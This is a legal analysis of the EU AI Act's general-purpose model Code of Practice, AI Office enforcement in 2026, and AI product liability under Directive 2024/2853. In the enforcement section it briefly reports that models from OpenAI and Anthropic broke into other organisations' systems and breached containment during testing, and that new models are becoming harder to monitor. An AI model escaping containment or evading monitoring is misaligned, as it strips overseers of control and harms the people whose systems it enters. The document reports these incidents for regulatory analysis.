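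The requirements in the right-hand column are stronger than critics of risk lists might expect. Once a signatory has identified an unlisted risk as systemic, it must develop scenarios, run evaluations, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable. The weak point is the earlier step, where the signatory decides which unlisted risks to identify as systemic.

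An update to GPT-4o flattered users too much. A provider of such a model using the open route would have good reason to put sycophancy on its initial list, since the Code gives public mental health as an example and lists the number of users as a source of risk. To stay on the list, sycophancy must then qualify as a systemic risk. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, be able to spread at scale, and be specific to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines by reference to the most advanced models. A flattering chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could plausibly meet the first two conditions. On the third, the provider could argue that the risk doesn't come from advanced capabilities, because much weaker models flatter people too. If that argument succeeds, sycophancy comes off the list and none of the later steps applies to it.

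One reply to this argument is that a more capable model may be far more persuasive, remember more about its users and hold longer conversations, so the risk may increase with capability even if capability did not create it. The Code also directs signatories to interpret its appendix in good faith, considering how likely and severe the harm is. But the provider makes the first judgment, and a provider in a hurry has a defensible reason to interpret the appendix narrowly.

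Measure 3.2 of the Code requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviours, but only for each systemic risk that the signatory has already identified. This limits its use as a safeguard against unlisted failures. A tester exploring how a model might help hackers could find a quite different problem, which the signatory would then have to consider, but the measure doesn't require testers to look for problems unconnected with an identified risk.

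### The dispute over which risks to name

The first draft of the Code, from November 2024, named six types of systemic risk: earlier versions of the present four, large-scale discrimination, and the automated use of models for AI research. Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, was among those that criticized this selection. In the third draft, from March 2025, the drafters kept four compulsory risks and moved discrimination to a list that providers only had to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act protested that this made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and democracy voluntary.

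The final text partly accommodated them. Signatories "will draw upon" the longer set of examples, so they cannot ignore discrimination, although they may conclude that their model poses no systemic risk of that kind.

The short list is defensible. The four risks are severe, the drafters took international approaches into account in choosing them, and a capability threshold is easier to imagine for designing a pathogen than for eroding privacy. The Act's definition of systemic risk also favours dangers that appear only at the frontier. But the examples outside the four include harms people have already suffered, such as discrimination and fake intimate images, while some of the compulsory risks still lie largely in the future. The list can therefore be well chosen for catastrophes and still leave more common harms to the provider's discretion.

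The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes the statutory duty more broadly than the Code's list suggests. Its examples of large-scale risks are the Code's four plus threats to fundamental rights. An announcement is not a legal interpretation, but a signatory would find it awkward to argue to the Commission that fundamental rights were outside the duty's scope.

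Updating the list is also difficult. In a statement published with the chapter, its chairs and vice-chairs recommended a regular review, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also warned that nobody in the AI Office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development and considering what it meant for the Office's work, and they asked for a foresight unit. Without one, the four risks of 2025 could remain the only compulsory ones for longer than intended.

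### Near misses and monitoring after release

The Code is stricter than the high-risk rules about near misses, events that nearly caused harm. Signatories must take near misses into account when they look for risks. A near miss involving their own model or a similar one can also require them to reassess their safety framework or update their Model Report, the document in which they justify to the AI Office their decision to release a model.

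Signatories to the Code of Practice don't have to file an incident report for each near miss, such as when a model almost disables a hospital's computers but an engineer stops it in time. But if the event seriously undermines a signatory's reasons for thinking the model acceptable, the signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time and give the AI Office access within five business days of confirming the update. The Office could therefore learn of a near miss within weeks, or never, depending on how serious the signatory thinks it was.

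For actual serious incidents the Code sets deadlines for a first report. They run from the moment the signatory learns that its model was involved, directly or indirectly:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, including mental health, to property or to the environment, and for breaches of fundamental-rights obligations.

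These deadlines apply whatever the cause and whether or not the risk is one of the four. They partly fill the gap that Article 73 leaves for systems that aren't on a high-risk list. If such a chatbot contributes to a suicide, a signatory that supplies the underlying model would have ten days to tell the AI Office.

Monitoring after release is more closely tied to the risks the signatory has already identified. Measure 3.5 requires the signatory to gather information about whether *a systemic risk* might have become unacceptable, with methods such as user feedback, bug bounties, and watching public forums for patterns of use. In practice these methods pick up all sorts of complaints. A company watching a forum for signs of hacking could also see many posts from people who say a chatbot has become their only friend, and Measure 2.1 would then require it to take the relevant information into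 account when it next searches for risks.

Signatories to the Code must generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safety measures. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Once an evaluator publishes findings about a neglected risk, it is much harder for any provider to call that risk unforeseeable.

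### What signing changes for a provider

Many large developers have signed the Code of Practice, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press. It adds that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign.

The main benefit of signing the Code is simpler dealings with the regulator. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission said it would concentrate on whether signatories adhere to the Code. Providers that don't sign must explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's, and can expect more requests for information. Meta, which didn't sign, therefore has to persuade the Commission that its own approach is good enough.

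Signing can also affect the size of a fine. Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account the provider's commitments under a code of practice, which the guidelines describe as a possible mitigating factor. These commitments could also hurt a signatory, because a company that promised to search for risks beyond the four listed risks but didn't would find it hard to describe the omission as an honest misunderstanding.

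The Commission can fine a provider only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. This condition protects providers from fines for unlisted failures more than the Code does. A provider that could not have discovered a risk was not negligent in missing it, whether or not it signed the Code. A provider that knew of a systemic risk and left it out of its assessment has no such protection, because Article 55 requires providers to assess possible systemic risks in general, not only the four the Code lists.

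A provider can also be fined without having missed any risk. Article 101 allows fines for refusing to supply information, giving misleading answers, denying the Commission access to a model and failing to carry out a measure the Commission has requested. If a failure that could not have been found before release appears later and the Commission requests a safeguard, ignoring that request is an infringement, even if the provider was not at fault in releasing the model.

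### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties of general-purpose model providers began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year. Providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market on 2 August 2025 into compliance, so an older model may fail before that deadline without any breach of Article 55.

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office can demand information, evaluate models, require mitigation, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines. In guidance on its AI Act Service Desk, the European Commission says the first tool of choice is "technical compliance dialogues", discussions with providers about their practices, and that formal powers are available if dialogue isn't sufficient. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, sets the rules for inspecting a model and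 for proceedings that may end in a fine. Providers can comment on preliminary findings and see the case file.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. According to Mätzler, the Office expected providers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. It asked providers of models with systemic risk extra questions about Article 55.

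The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the Commission had written to more than 30 companies by 1 September, mostly about safety and copyright. Such requests are a preliminary step and do not open a formal investigation. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the safety questions covered protection against theft of the model by people or by AI, access for outside evaluators, the handling of outside safety recommendations, and monitoring of how people use a model after release. A company that does not answer can receive a second request, and then a fine.

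A second round followed incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems during testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies had volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In late November, the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* listed what the Commission had asked for: every instance in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed in their risk assessment and safety practices as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) adds that the Commission wants to know about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

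Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test environment, and lawyers cited by Constantin think the research exemption excludes testing from the Act. Signatories to the Code commit to managing risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope, so a signatory that fails to manage risks before release may breach the Code without breaking the law.

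The Commission has a better argument if a similar model is already on sale. A near miss or serious incident involving one model is a reason to update the Model Report of a similar model that has been released, and the Commission can ask why the provider still considers the released model acceptable.

### Whether the open route has force in practice

Public documents give some idea of how signatories choose their risks. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025, three months before the final Code. The framework tracked biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had removed persuasion from it, saying it would address that risk through other policies. The Code then required signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025, two months after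 the Code appeared. This timing is consistent with companies paying attention to a risk once a regulator has named it, but it doesn't prove that the Code was the reason.

Developers also test for harms beyond the four listed risks. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would add emotional reliance on its chatbot, and mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm, to its standard safety tests for new models. These are the sort of harms to public mental health that the open route is meant to catch. But a company would be committed to justifying its criteria to the AI Office, and to holding back the release if the risk were unacceptable, only if it treated the problem as a systemic risk under the Code rather than as an ordinary product test.

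The public cannot usually tell which of the two a company has chosen. Signatories give their full Model Reports to the AI Office but need to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full report must describe how the signatory searched for risks under the five broad types, and must describe and justify the systemic risks it found. A signatory that made only a superficial search and found the same four risks would have to document that process, and the Office could challenge it.

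So far the Office's publicly known questions have concerned security, outside evaluation, monitoring and loss of control. This is understandable after the summer's incidents, but these subjects are close to the specified risks. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the Office, has a slightly wider agenda. In November it discussed the four specified risks together with "socio-technical risks", which could include dependence on chatbots or discrimination. Uuk reports that another advisory body, the AI Act Advisory Forum, has considered working on AI companions. Neither body's work has yet led to a public demand that a provider assess a particular unlisted risk.

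Staffing may determine how much more the Office can do. Agence Europe reported earlier in 2026 that 40 of the Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups complain that the most demanding duties rely on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations.

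The open route is harder to verify than the list. An official can check in an afternoon whether a Model Report has a chapter on cyber offence. To find out whether a provider overlooked something, the official needs an independent idea of what the model might do wrong and enough time with the model to test it. The official could start with less effort by asking each signatory which candidate risks it considered and why it rejected any of them. Signatories already have to record the key decisions in their risk assessments and produce those records on request.

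## Checking whether the failure makes the product defective under EU law

In the EU, a person injured by an AI system would usually start with a product liability claim. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and makes the manufacturer of a defective product pay for the damage even if it took every care. The victim must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them.

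### Which AI products the new rules cover

Software is now expressly a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and the Directive's recitals treat the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. A free chatbot counts as a product if a company supplies it in the course of business. The Directive excludes free and open-source software only when someone develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. A victim can also sue the maker of a defective component, so the developer of a language model may be liable along with the firm that built a chatbot on it.

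Under recital 13, information is not a product, so the Directive doesn't apply to the content of an e-book. The developer of a chatbot that recommended a lethal dose of a medicine might argue that the advice is information too, and courts will have to settle the point. The victim's best answer is that the claim concerns the software that generated the advice, and that, under the same recital, software can cause damage "through its execution".

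The new rules cover products that first reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. The original date was 9 December, but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed it in May. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one, even if the change came from an update or from the system's own continued learning. If a company replaces the model behind a 2025 chatbot with a much more powerful one in 2027, the new rules will probably apply from then on. A small bug fix would not bring the chatbot under the new rules.

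### National laws

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), Germany's parliament passed a new Product Liability Act on 8 October, and the federal law gazette published it on 27 October. The federal government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), closely followed the Directive's articles on defect and damage.

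Austria is late in implementing the Directive. Its justice ministry consulted on a draft until 12 November, but by 4 December the government had not put a bill before parliament. Until Austria passes a law, an Austrian victim normally can't enforce the Directive itself against a private company, because directives bind states. Once the implementation deadline has passed, Austrian courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can.

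Article 3 of the Directive forbids member states from setting stricter or more lenient rules unless the Directive allows it, and Article 15 requires them to ensure that neither a contract nor national law limits a manufacturer's liability to the victim. A member state therefore could not copy the Illinois bill and give AI developers immunity from these claims.

### The defect test

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that EU or national law requires. A product whose developer met every legal requirement can still be defective on the first ground, which depends on what the public at large is entitled to expect and is not limited to a list of failures.

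A court must consider all circumstances, including the nine listed in Article 7(2). The table shows how those nine apply to the system that sends whispered emergency calls to the back of the queue.

| Circumstance | How it might bear on the whispered calls |
|---|---|
| Presentation, design and instructions | The provider advertised the system for all emergency calls |
| Reasonably foreseeable use | People hiding from an intruder whisper |
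| Ability to keep learning or gain new features | The system may have learned from past calls to rank quiet ones lower |
| Foreseeable effect of other products used with it | Phones compress sound in different ways |
| Time of release, or the later time when the manufacturer gave up control | If the provider can still update the system, a court can apply more recent expectations |
| Relevant product safety requirements | The system passed every required test |
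| Recalls and other safety interventions | An authority has ordered the provider to fix the system |
| Specific needs of the intended users | Callers are in danger, and some can't speak up |
| Failure of a protective product to do its job | The system exists to get help to people in time |

In this example only the safety requirements favour the provider, and how much they help should depend on what the rule-makers considered. A court might hesitate to expect a lower error rate if an expert agency had studied whispered speech and set a tolerable one. But if nobody who wrote the requirements thought about whispering, passing the tests is little evidence of whether the public could expect the system to cope with it.

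Recital 32 bears directly on unlisted failures. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A developer can therefore hardly defend itself by showing that its model behaved unexpectedly. But a recital only guides how a law is interpreted and creates no separate rule, so the victim must still show that the product was less safe than people could expect.

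A long list of warnings does not protect a developer either, because under recital 31 manufacturers cannot avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects". However, a later, safer version does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a provider can fix the whispering problem without conceding the case.

The test is harder to apply when the public has no settled expectation. Most people would expect an emergency line to handle a frightened whisper. It is much less clear how safe they are entitled to expect a chatbot to be for a lonely user who talks to it for six hours a day, especially if they know that chatbots flatter people. In *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, Nicolas (2026) expects that courts will have to work out when software errors justify a claim. Until they do, neither side can predict the result of such a case with much confidence.

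### What a breach proves and what compliance does not

Breaking a safety rule hurts a developer far more than following one helps. Article 10(2)(b) requires a court to presume a product defective if the claimant shows that it breaches a mandatory product safety requirement. The manufacturer can rebut this presumption, which applies only if the requirement was "intended to protect against the risk of the damage suffered by the injured person". For example, if the emergency-call system lacked a required defence against hackers, that breach should not trigger the presumption for a caller whose whisper the system misread.

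It is uncertain how closely the requirement must match the failure. Article 10 refers to the risk of the *damage*, here injury to a caller, rather than to the particular technical fault. A claimant could argue that Article 9 of the AI Act, on risk management, exists to protect people's health from any foreseeable hazard. On that reading, a provider that never looked for speech problems would face the presumption even though no rule mentions whispering.

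The provider could reply that Article 9 regulates how a company manages risk and is not a safety requirement for the product. The claimant seems to have the better argument. Article 8 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems themselves to comply with Article 9, and recital 46 of the Directive extends the presumption to products that lack a legally required means of logging their operation, even though logging does not directly protect anyone from injury. The provider's reply is stronger for the quality management duty in Article 17, because that duty falls on the company.

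This argument can't succeed until the AI Act's delayed high-risk duties begin to apply, because a product can't breach a duty before then. In the meantime, a claimant needs another mandatory rule. Recital 46 mentions the General Product Safety Regulation, which requires consumer products to be safe, so it covers unlisted hazards. But proving that a product broke this general duty takes much the same evidence as proving that it was defective, so the presumption would save the claimant little work.

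Article 10 of the Directive does not presume that a compliant product is safe. Utah's statute creates a presumption in favour of compliant products, but Article 3 would probably prevent a member state from doing the same. Following a harmonised standard may still help a developer indirectly. If a civil court applied the AI Act's presumption of conformity, the claimant would find it harder to show a breach of the requirements that the standard covers. A claimant who could not show a breach would lose the benefit of Article 10(2)(b) but could still prove the defect in another way.

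The asymmetry therefore protects developers somewhat when a failure is on no list. The victim of a listed failure can show that a rule was broken, and the manufacturer must then explain why the product was safe anyway. Without a broken rule, the injured caller must normally establish what the system did with the call, why people could expect better, and how the delay led to the injury. This will usually require an expert and access to the provider's records. The intruder's role would not reduce the provider's liability, because Article 13 rules out a reduction for a third party's acts.

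Causation can also be harder to prove for the first victims of a new kind of failure. Article 10(3) presumes a causal link when a defect typically causes the kind of damage that occurred, but under recital 47 courts should judge this mainly from similar cases, and there may be none for a new failure. Later victims are in a better position because recital 30 would let a court find a product defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. For software, one successful claim against a version of a model could therefore help everyone else harmed by that version.

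### What the victim can do without a broken rule

#### Disclosure

Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its data, and the court can require it to present them in an understandable form. If the defendant does not disclose the required evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

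This is a large change in some countries. German civil procedure, for example, generally had no disclosure duty on this scale, according to an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. The DIHK, the umbrella body of Germany's chambers of commerce, objected that the bill's rules on evidence went further than the Directive required and would burden companies disproportionately. The German government expected the disclosure rules to cost companies only about €26,000 a year in total, which suggests it foresaw few such orders.

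Disclosure helps a claimant most when the developer has already investigated the problem, since an internal email about whispered calls could decide the case. If the developer could have discovered the failure but didn't look for it, there may be no test results to disclose, and a developer that hands over an unhelpful file has still obeyed the order. The claimant could ask for call logs and complaints instead. But disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and recital 42 warns against "non-specific searches", so a claimant who can't yet say what went wrong may not obtain much.

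#### Obvious malfunction

A court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. An AI agent that deletes a family's photographs after someone asks it to rename them would probably qualify as an obvious malfunction, even if no standard includes a test for that failure.

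However, many AI failures look like normal operation. A chatbot gives dangerous advice in the same fluent prose as good advice, and the emergency-call system assigns a low priority to a whispered call just as it does to a trivial one. The claimant may then need hundreds of examples to show that anything is wrong, and it is hard to call a malfunction obvious when detecting it takes a statistical study.

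#### Excessive difficulty

Article 10(4) is probably the most useful provision for victims of opaque AI systems. It applies if, even after disclosure, the claimant has excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link, in particular because the case is technically or scientifically complex. The claimant then needs to show only that the defect or the link is likely, and the court must presume it.

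This helps because, according to recital 48, the usual standard of proof in national law often requires a high degree of probability, which may be unattainable if the claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. Machine learning is one of the recital's examples of complex technology. The claimant must argue that the case is excessively difficult to prove, but doesn't have to prove that difficulty or explain which features of the AI system cause it.

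Suppose the injured caller's expert finds that the system gave low priority to 30 of 40 whispered test calls but to only two of 40 spoken ones with the same words, and can't say which part of the model is responsible. A court could reasonably conclude that a defect is likely and presume it. The provider would then have to rebut the presumption, for example by showing that the test recordings were unrealistic. The claimant still needs access to the system or its data to produce such numbers, so using the presumption may depend on a successful request for disclosure.

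Courts will decide case by case what counts as excessive. A developer can argue that a claimant with full logs and a competent expert faces an ordinary technical dispute, and generous disclosure may strengthen this argument.

### When a legal requirement caused the defect

Under Article 11(1)(d), a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements". Recital 49 limits this defence to cases in which compliance was "precisely the reason" for the defect, so compliance alone does not exempt a manufacturer.

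Suppose a law required every chatbot to end a conversation as soon as a user mentioned self-harm, and a user in crisis attempted suicide after being cut off. If the law left the developer no safer way to comply, the developer would have a good defence, because the law itself required the dangerous behaviour. But if the law only required the chatbot to display a helpline number, and the chatbot displayed it and then encouraged the user to self-harm, the defence would fail, because complying with the law did not cause the encouragement.

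Most unlisted failures resemble the second example. A list that never mentions whispering doesn't require anyone to build a system that misreads whispers. The defence is plausible only when a mandatory safeguard against a listed risk creates an unlisted one.

Following a voluntary standard does not normally qualify either. If a provider adopts a harmonised standard and the standard's method proves dangerous, the danger comes from a choice that the law did not require. The same is true of the Code of Practice.

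A developer could object that the Court of Justice treats harmonised standards as part of EU law, and that Article 11 refers to "legal requirements" whereas Article 10 refers to "mandatory" ones. This argument has some merit but would probably fail, because a rule that a company is free to ignore is not a requirement in any ordinary sense. The answer would change if a law made a particular standard binding.

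Article 11 also contains a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered, which may matter more for unlisted failures.

### Harms outside the Directive

A claimant can win every argument about defect and still receive nothing, because Article 6 limits compensation to a second list. It covers only three types of damage to natural persons:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised damage to psychological health;
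- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used exclusively for professional purposes;
- destruction or corruption of data that the victim does not use for professional purposes.

Under Recital 24, pure economic loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves trigger liability. If a fraud detector wrongly locks thousands of people out of their accounts, they can't recover the resulting late-payment fees under the Directive. If a biased recruitment tool rejects a woman's application, she can't claim for the discrimination or the lost salary. This holds whether or not the developer knew of the fault before release.

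Article 6's list of damage types can protect a developer more firmly than a list of risks or tests. A court can treat a failure that no regulation mentions as a defect, but it can't add a type of damage to Article 6. A developer that relies on the list also doesn't have to show compliance. Companies can't claim for their own losses under these rules, so if an AI agent escaped from a test environment and damaged another company's servers, that company would need a different legal basis for its claim.

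The boundaries can look arbitrary. Suppose a coding agent wipes a freelance designer's computer. The designer can claim for lost family photographs, but not for client files or files used both privately and for work. The rule for physical property is more generous, so if the agent ruined the computer itself, the designer could claim for it even though they used it for both purposes. A victim who can restore the data from a backup for free has not necessarily suffered a material loss.

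A claim for harm to mental health depends largely on a diagnosis. A teenager who becomes dependent on a companion chatbot and withdraws from friends has no claim on that ground alone. If a doctor certifies a depressive illness that affects the teenager's general health, Article 6 covers that type of damage, but the family must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the illness. A person whose face appears in a fake nude image can't claim under the Directive for the invasion of privacy but might be able to claim for a resulting illness.

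Someone with a covered injury can also claim for some losses that would otherwise be excluded. If a diagnostic system misses skin cancer more often in patients with dark skin, a patient whose cancer it missed can claim for the injury and the income lost because of it, since Article 6 covers all material losses that result from the listed damage. The patient would not receive anything extra for the discrimination, and compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law.

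The Directive does not affect claims on other grounds. The locked-out account holders may have a contract with their bank, and the rejected applicant may be able to use equality or data protection law. They would have to meet the conditions of those laws without the Directive's presumptions. A victim with no contract or specific statute to rely on would usually have to prove negligence, and the EU has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have made this easier in AI cases.

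## Checking whether the developer can plead that nobody could have known

Under EU product liability law, a developer can avoid paying compensation for a defective AI system if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect in time. This development-risk defence comes closer than any other rule in that law to excusing an unlisted failure. It depends on whether scientific and technical knowledge made the defect discoverable, so a risk list matters only as evidence of that knowledge.

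### The 1985 and 2024 wordings

The dispute over this defence goes back to thalidomide, a drug that a German company sold from 1957 and that doctors prescribed to pregnant women for nausea. According to Izquierdo Grau's *The Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age*, about 4,000 babies had malformations as a result. Legislators had to decide who should pay when a product causes harm that science could not yet detect. A 1976 draft directive made manufacturers pay, but in 1979 the European Parliament proposed exempting them. As a compromise, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985) included the defence in Article 7(e) but let each country leave it out of its national law.

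The British government kept the defence. In Hansard's *HL Deb 09 December 1985 vol 469 c94WA* (1985), a minister explained that without it, insurance costs could rise significantly and innovation could suffer, especially in high-risk industries. The 1985 Directive required the Council to decide, after a report due ten years later, whether to repeal the defence. It survived, and when the Commission consulted the public before proposing a new directive in 2022, most respondents opposed removing it.

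The European Union's 2024 Directive keeps the defence in Article 11(1)(e), with these changes:

| Point | 1985 Directive | 2024 Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge that counts | "The state of scientific and technical knowledge" | The "objective" state of that knowledge |
| Relevant time | When the producer put the product into circulation | When the product reached the market or entered service, or while it was within the manufacturer's control |
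| National exclusions | Any country could exclude the defence for all products | Countries may keep existing exclusions, but new ones must be limited to specific categories of products |

The word "objective" only confirms how the Court of Justice had already interpreted the old text. The change in the relevant time matters much more for AI. The 1985 wording still applies to products too old for the new Directive.

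### Knowledge that arrives after release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot in January 2027. In June, researchers publish evidence that very long conversations lead models of this type to encourage self-starvation, and in October a user falls seriously ill after months of such conversations. The 1985 wording would have excluded the June study because it counted only knowledge at the time of release. Under the 2024 wording, the study counts if the company still controlled the chatbot in June.

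The company almost certainly had control of its model, because Article 4(5) treats a product as within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can supply software updates, either itself or through someone else. A developer that runs a model on its own servers therefore has to keep up with the science until it shuts the model down. The Directive gives the developer no grace period after a study appears, although the developer may need weeks to read the study, test its own model and fix the problem.

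A developer could argue that it only has to prove the defect was undiscoverable at release, because Article 11(1)(e) joins the time of release and the period of control with the word "or". This reading would make the added words about the period of control almost pointless. It also fits badly with recital 52 of the European Union's Directive, which mentions only that period. A court is more likely to require proof for the whole period.

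Taken literally, however, the whole period could include the time after the damage, since a developer may control a model for years. A study published in December would then defeat the defence for an illness in October. A court would presumably consider only what was known by the date of the damage, because no developer can act on research that hasn't been done yet, but the Directive doesn't specify this.

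Models that people download and run themselves are harder to classify. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't make anyone install it. Article 4(5), as worded, seems to treat the ability to supply an update as enough for control. But under Recital 51, a manufacturer should not be liable for missing security updates if installing them is beyond its control. A developer could ask a court to apply the same idea to downloaded models.

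A substantial update makes the model a new product, so the developer must then take into account everything researchers had found by the date of the update.

Article 17 normally ends a victim's right to compensation ten years after the product's release, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear. Only a substantial modification restarts this period. A developer that improves a hosted model through smaller updates must keep up with new research throughout, but the ten years still run from the original release.

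The Directive does not bar the development-risk defence for safety-critical AI, although some vendors' web pages state that it does. Article 11(2) restricts software developers only by removing the defence in point (c), under which a manufacturer can show that the defect probably arose after release. A manufacturer loses that defence when the defect is due to software within its control or to a missing safety update. Article 11(2) makes no exception to the development-risk defence, which is in point (e), and the Directive does not distinguish between a diagnostic system and a toy.

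Izquierdo Grau, who analysed the 2022 proposal, makes a similar mistake in concluding that a manufacturer cannot use the defence at all while it controls the product. Point (e) of the final text contradicts that conclusion by expressly referring to the period of control.

The emergency-call system shows how the two defences differ. If a phone maker's new audio compression caused the system to misread frightened voices, the provider could not escape liability just because the problem began after release. It could still argue that nobody could have discovered the problem before the first callers were harmed. That argument would fail for callers harmed after complaints or call data had made the pattern visible.

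### Whose knowledge counts

The leading ruling on the defence is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). Britain had worded the defence differently in its Consumer Protection Act 1987, and made it depend on whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence, because a producer could escape liability by taking its industry's usual precautions.

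The Commission lost, mainly because it could not cite any British judgment that had applied the Act in that way. But the Court explained that a producer must prove the defect could not have been discovered using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge from any field that was accessible at the time. The producer's own ignorance of the defect is not enough, and the defence is "not specifically directed at the practices and safety standards in use" in its industry.

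The Court did not say how accessible knowledge has to be and left national courts to decide. Its Advocate General, Giuseppe Tesauro, had offered more guidance in his opinion, which legalguide.ie's *Product Liability II* quotes. In his view, one isolated scientific opinion that a product may be dangerous is enough to make the risk foreseeable, even if every other expert disagrees. But he would not blame a European manufacturer for missing a study by an academic in Manchuria published only in a local Chinese-language journal.

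The first half of this guidance is strict, because a single published warning can remove the defence. In December 1961 *The Lancet* published a letter from an Australian doctor, William McBride, suggesting that thalidomide was causing birth defects. On Tesauro's approach, a manufacturer that sold the drug after that letter would have lost the defence, however many experts doubted McBride. An AI developer would likewise lose it after one credible preprint or a well-documented blog post by an outside tester.

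The exception for obscure research has probably shrunk since 1997. Izquierdo Grau points out that machine translation and AI make it difficult to claim ignorance of work in another language. That claim would be especially weak from a developer whose own language models can translate Chinese.

The more important exception today may be research that companies keep to themselves. In a 2001 English case about infected blood, Mr Justice Burton suggested that the modern equivalent of the Manchurian journal was a company's unpublished research. If one AI laboratory discovers a dangerous behaviour and tells nobody, its competitors can argue that this knowledge was not accessible to them. The same may be true of a risk that a signatory to the Code of Practice describes only in its confidential Model Report to the AI Office.

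The laboratory that discovered the defect should not benefit from this exception, even if it argues that the test is objective and that its private knowledge is therefore irrelevant. The defence requires proof that the defect could not be discovered, and a company that has discovered it can hardly prove that.

Such a discovery could hurt competitors, because if the laboratory used only published methods, its result is evidence that others could have found the same defect. A victim may struggle to obtain that evidence, because the Directive's disclosure rules cover the defendant, and recital 43 leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

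### Risks that are known but impossible to detect

Developers often know that a system will sometimes fail without knowing when. The Queen's Bench Division considered such a risk in *A and others v National Blood Authority and another* (2001). The 114 claimants had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions after 1 March 1988. About one bag of blood in a hundred carried the infection. Doctors knew of the risk but could not avoid it, at first because nobody had identified the virus and then because they had no test for it. Britain began routine screening in September 1991.

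The blood authorities argued that a defect is undiscoverable if no one can tell which bag has it. They also had no choice about supplying blood, because hospitals depended on them. Burton rejected the defence. He held that it was unavailable once people knew, or should have known from accessible information, that this type of defect existed. A producer that continued to supply the product after that did so at its own risk. In his view, the defence was meant to protect producers against unknown defects, so it did not cover a type that was already known.

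Burton added that the authorities would have lost from 1 March 1990 even on their own interpretation, because by then it was possible to discover the infection in individual donations.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice had already rejected a similar defence from a mineral water company in 1995. One of the company's bottles had exploded and injured a customer because of a hairline crack that seven inspections had missed, in a factory that used the latest technology. Some lawyers understand the ruling to mean that the defence can never cover a one-off manufacturing flaw. Burton disagreed and thought that it could cover such a flaw once, before anyone knew that the problem existed. The point has limited importance for AI, because every copy of a model normally has the same flaws.

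An Amsterdam court reached a different result in *Scholten* (1999), where a patient caught HIV from a blood donor whose infection was too recent for any test to detect. The blood supplier put the chance of this at about one in a million. The court found the blood defective because the public was entitled to expect it to be free of HIV, but it accepted the development-risk defence. Under Burton's reasoning, the supplier should have lost because it knew of the risk well enough to estimate it.

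Burton's approach seems better. If the defence covered every known risk that a producer can't detect in the individual product, victims would lose in the cases where the producer can predict the number of injuries and insure against them. But his judgment doesn't bind courts in the EU, and the Court of Justice did not decide between the two approaches in its 1997 ruling.

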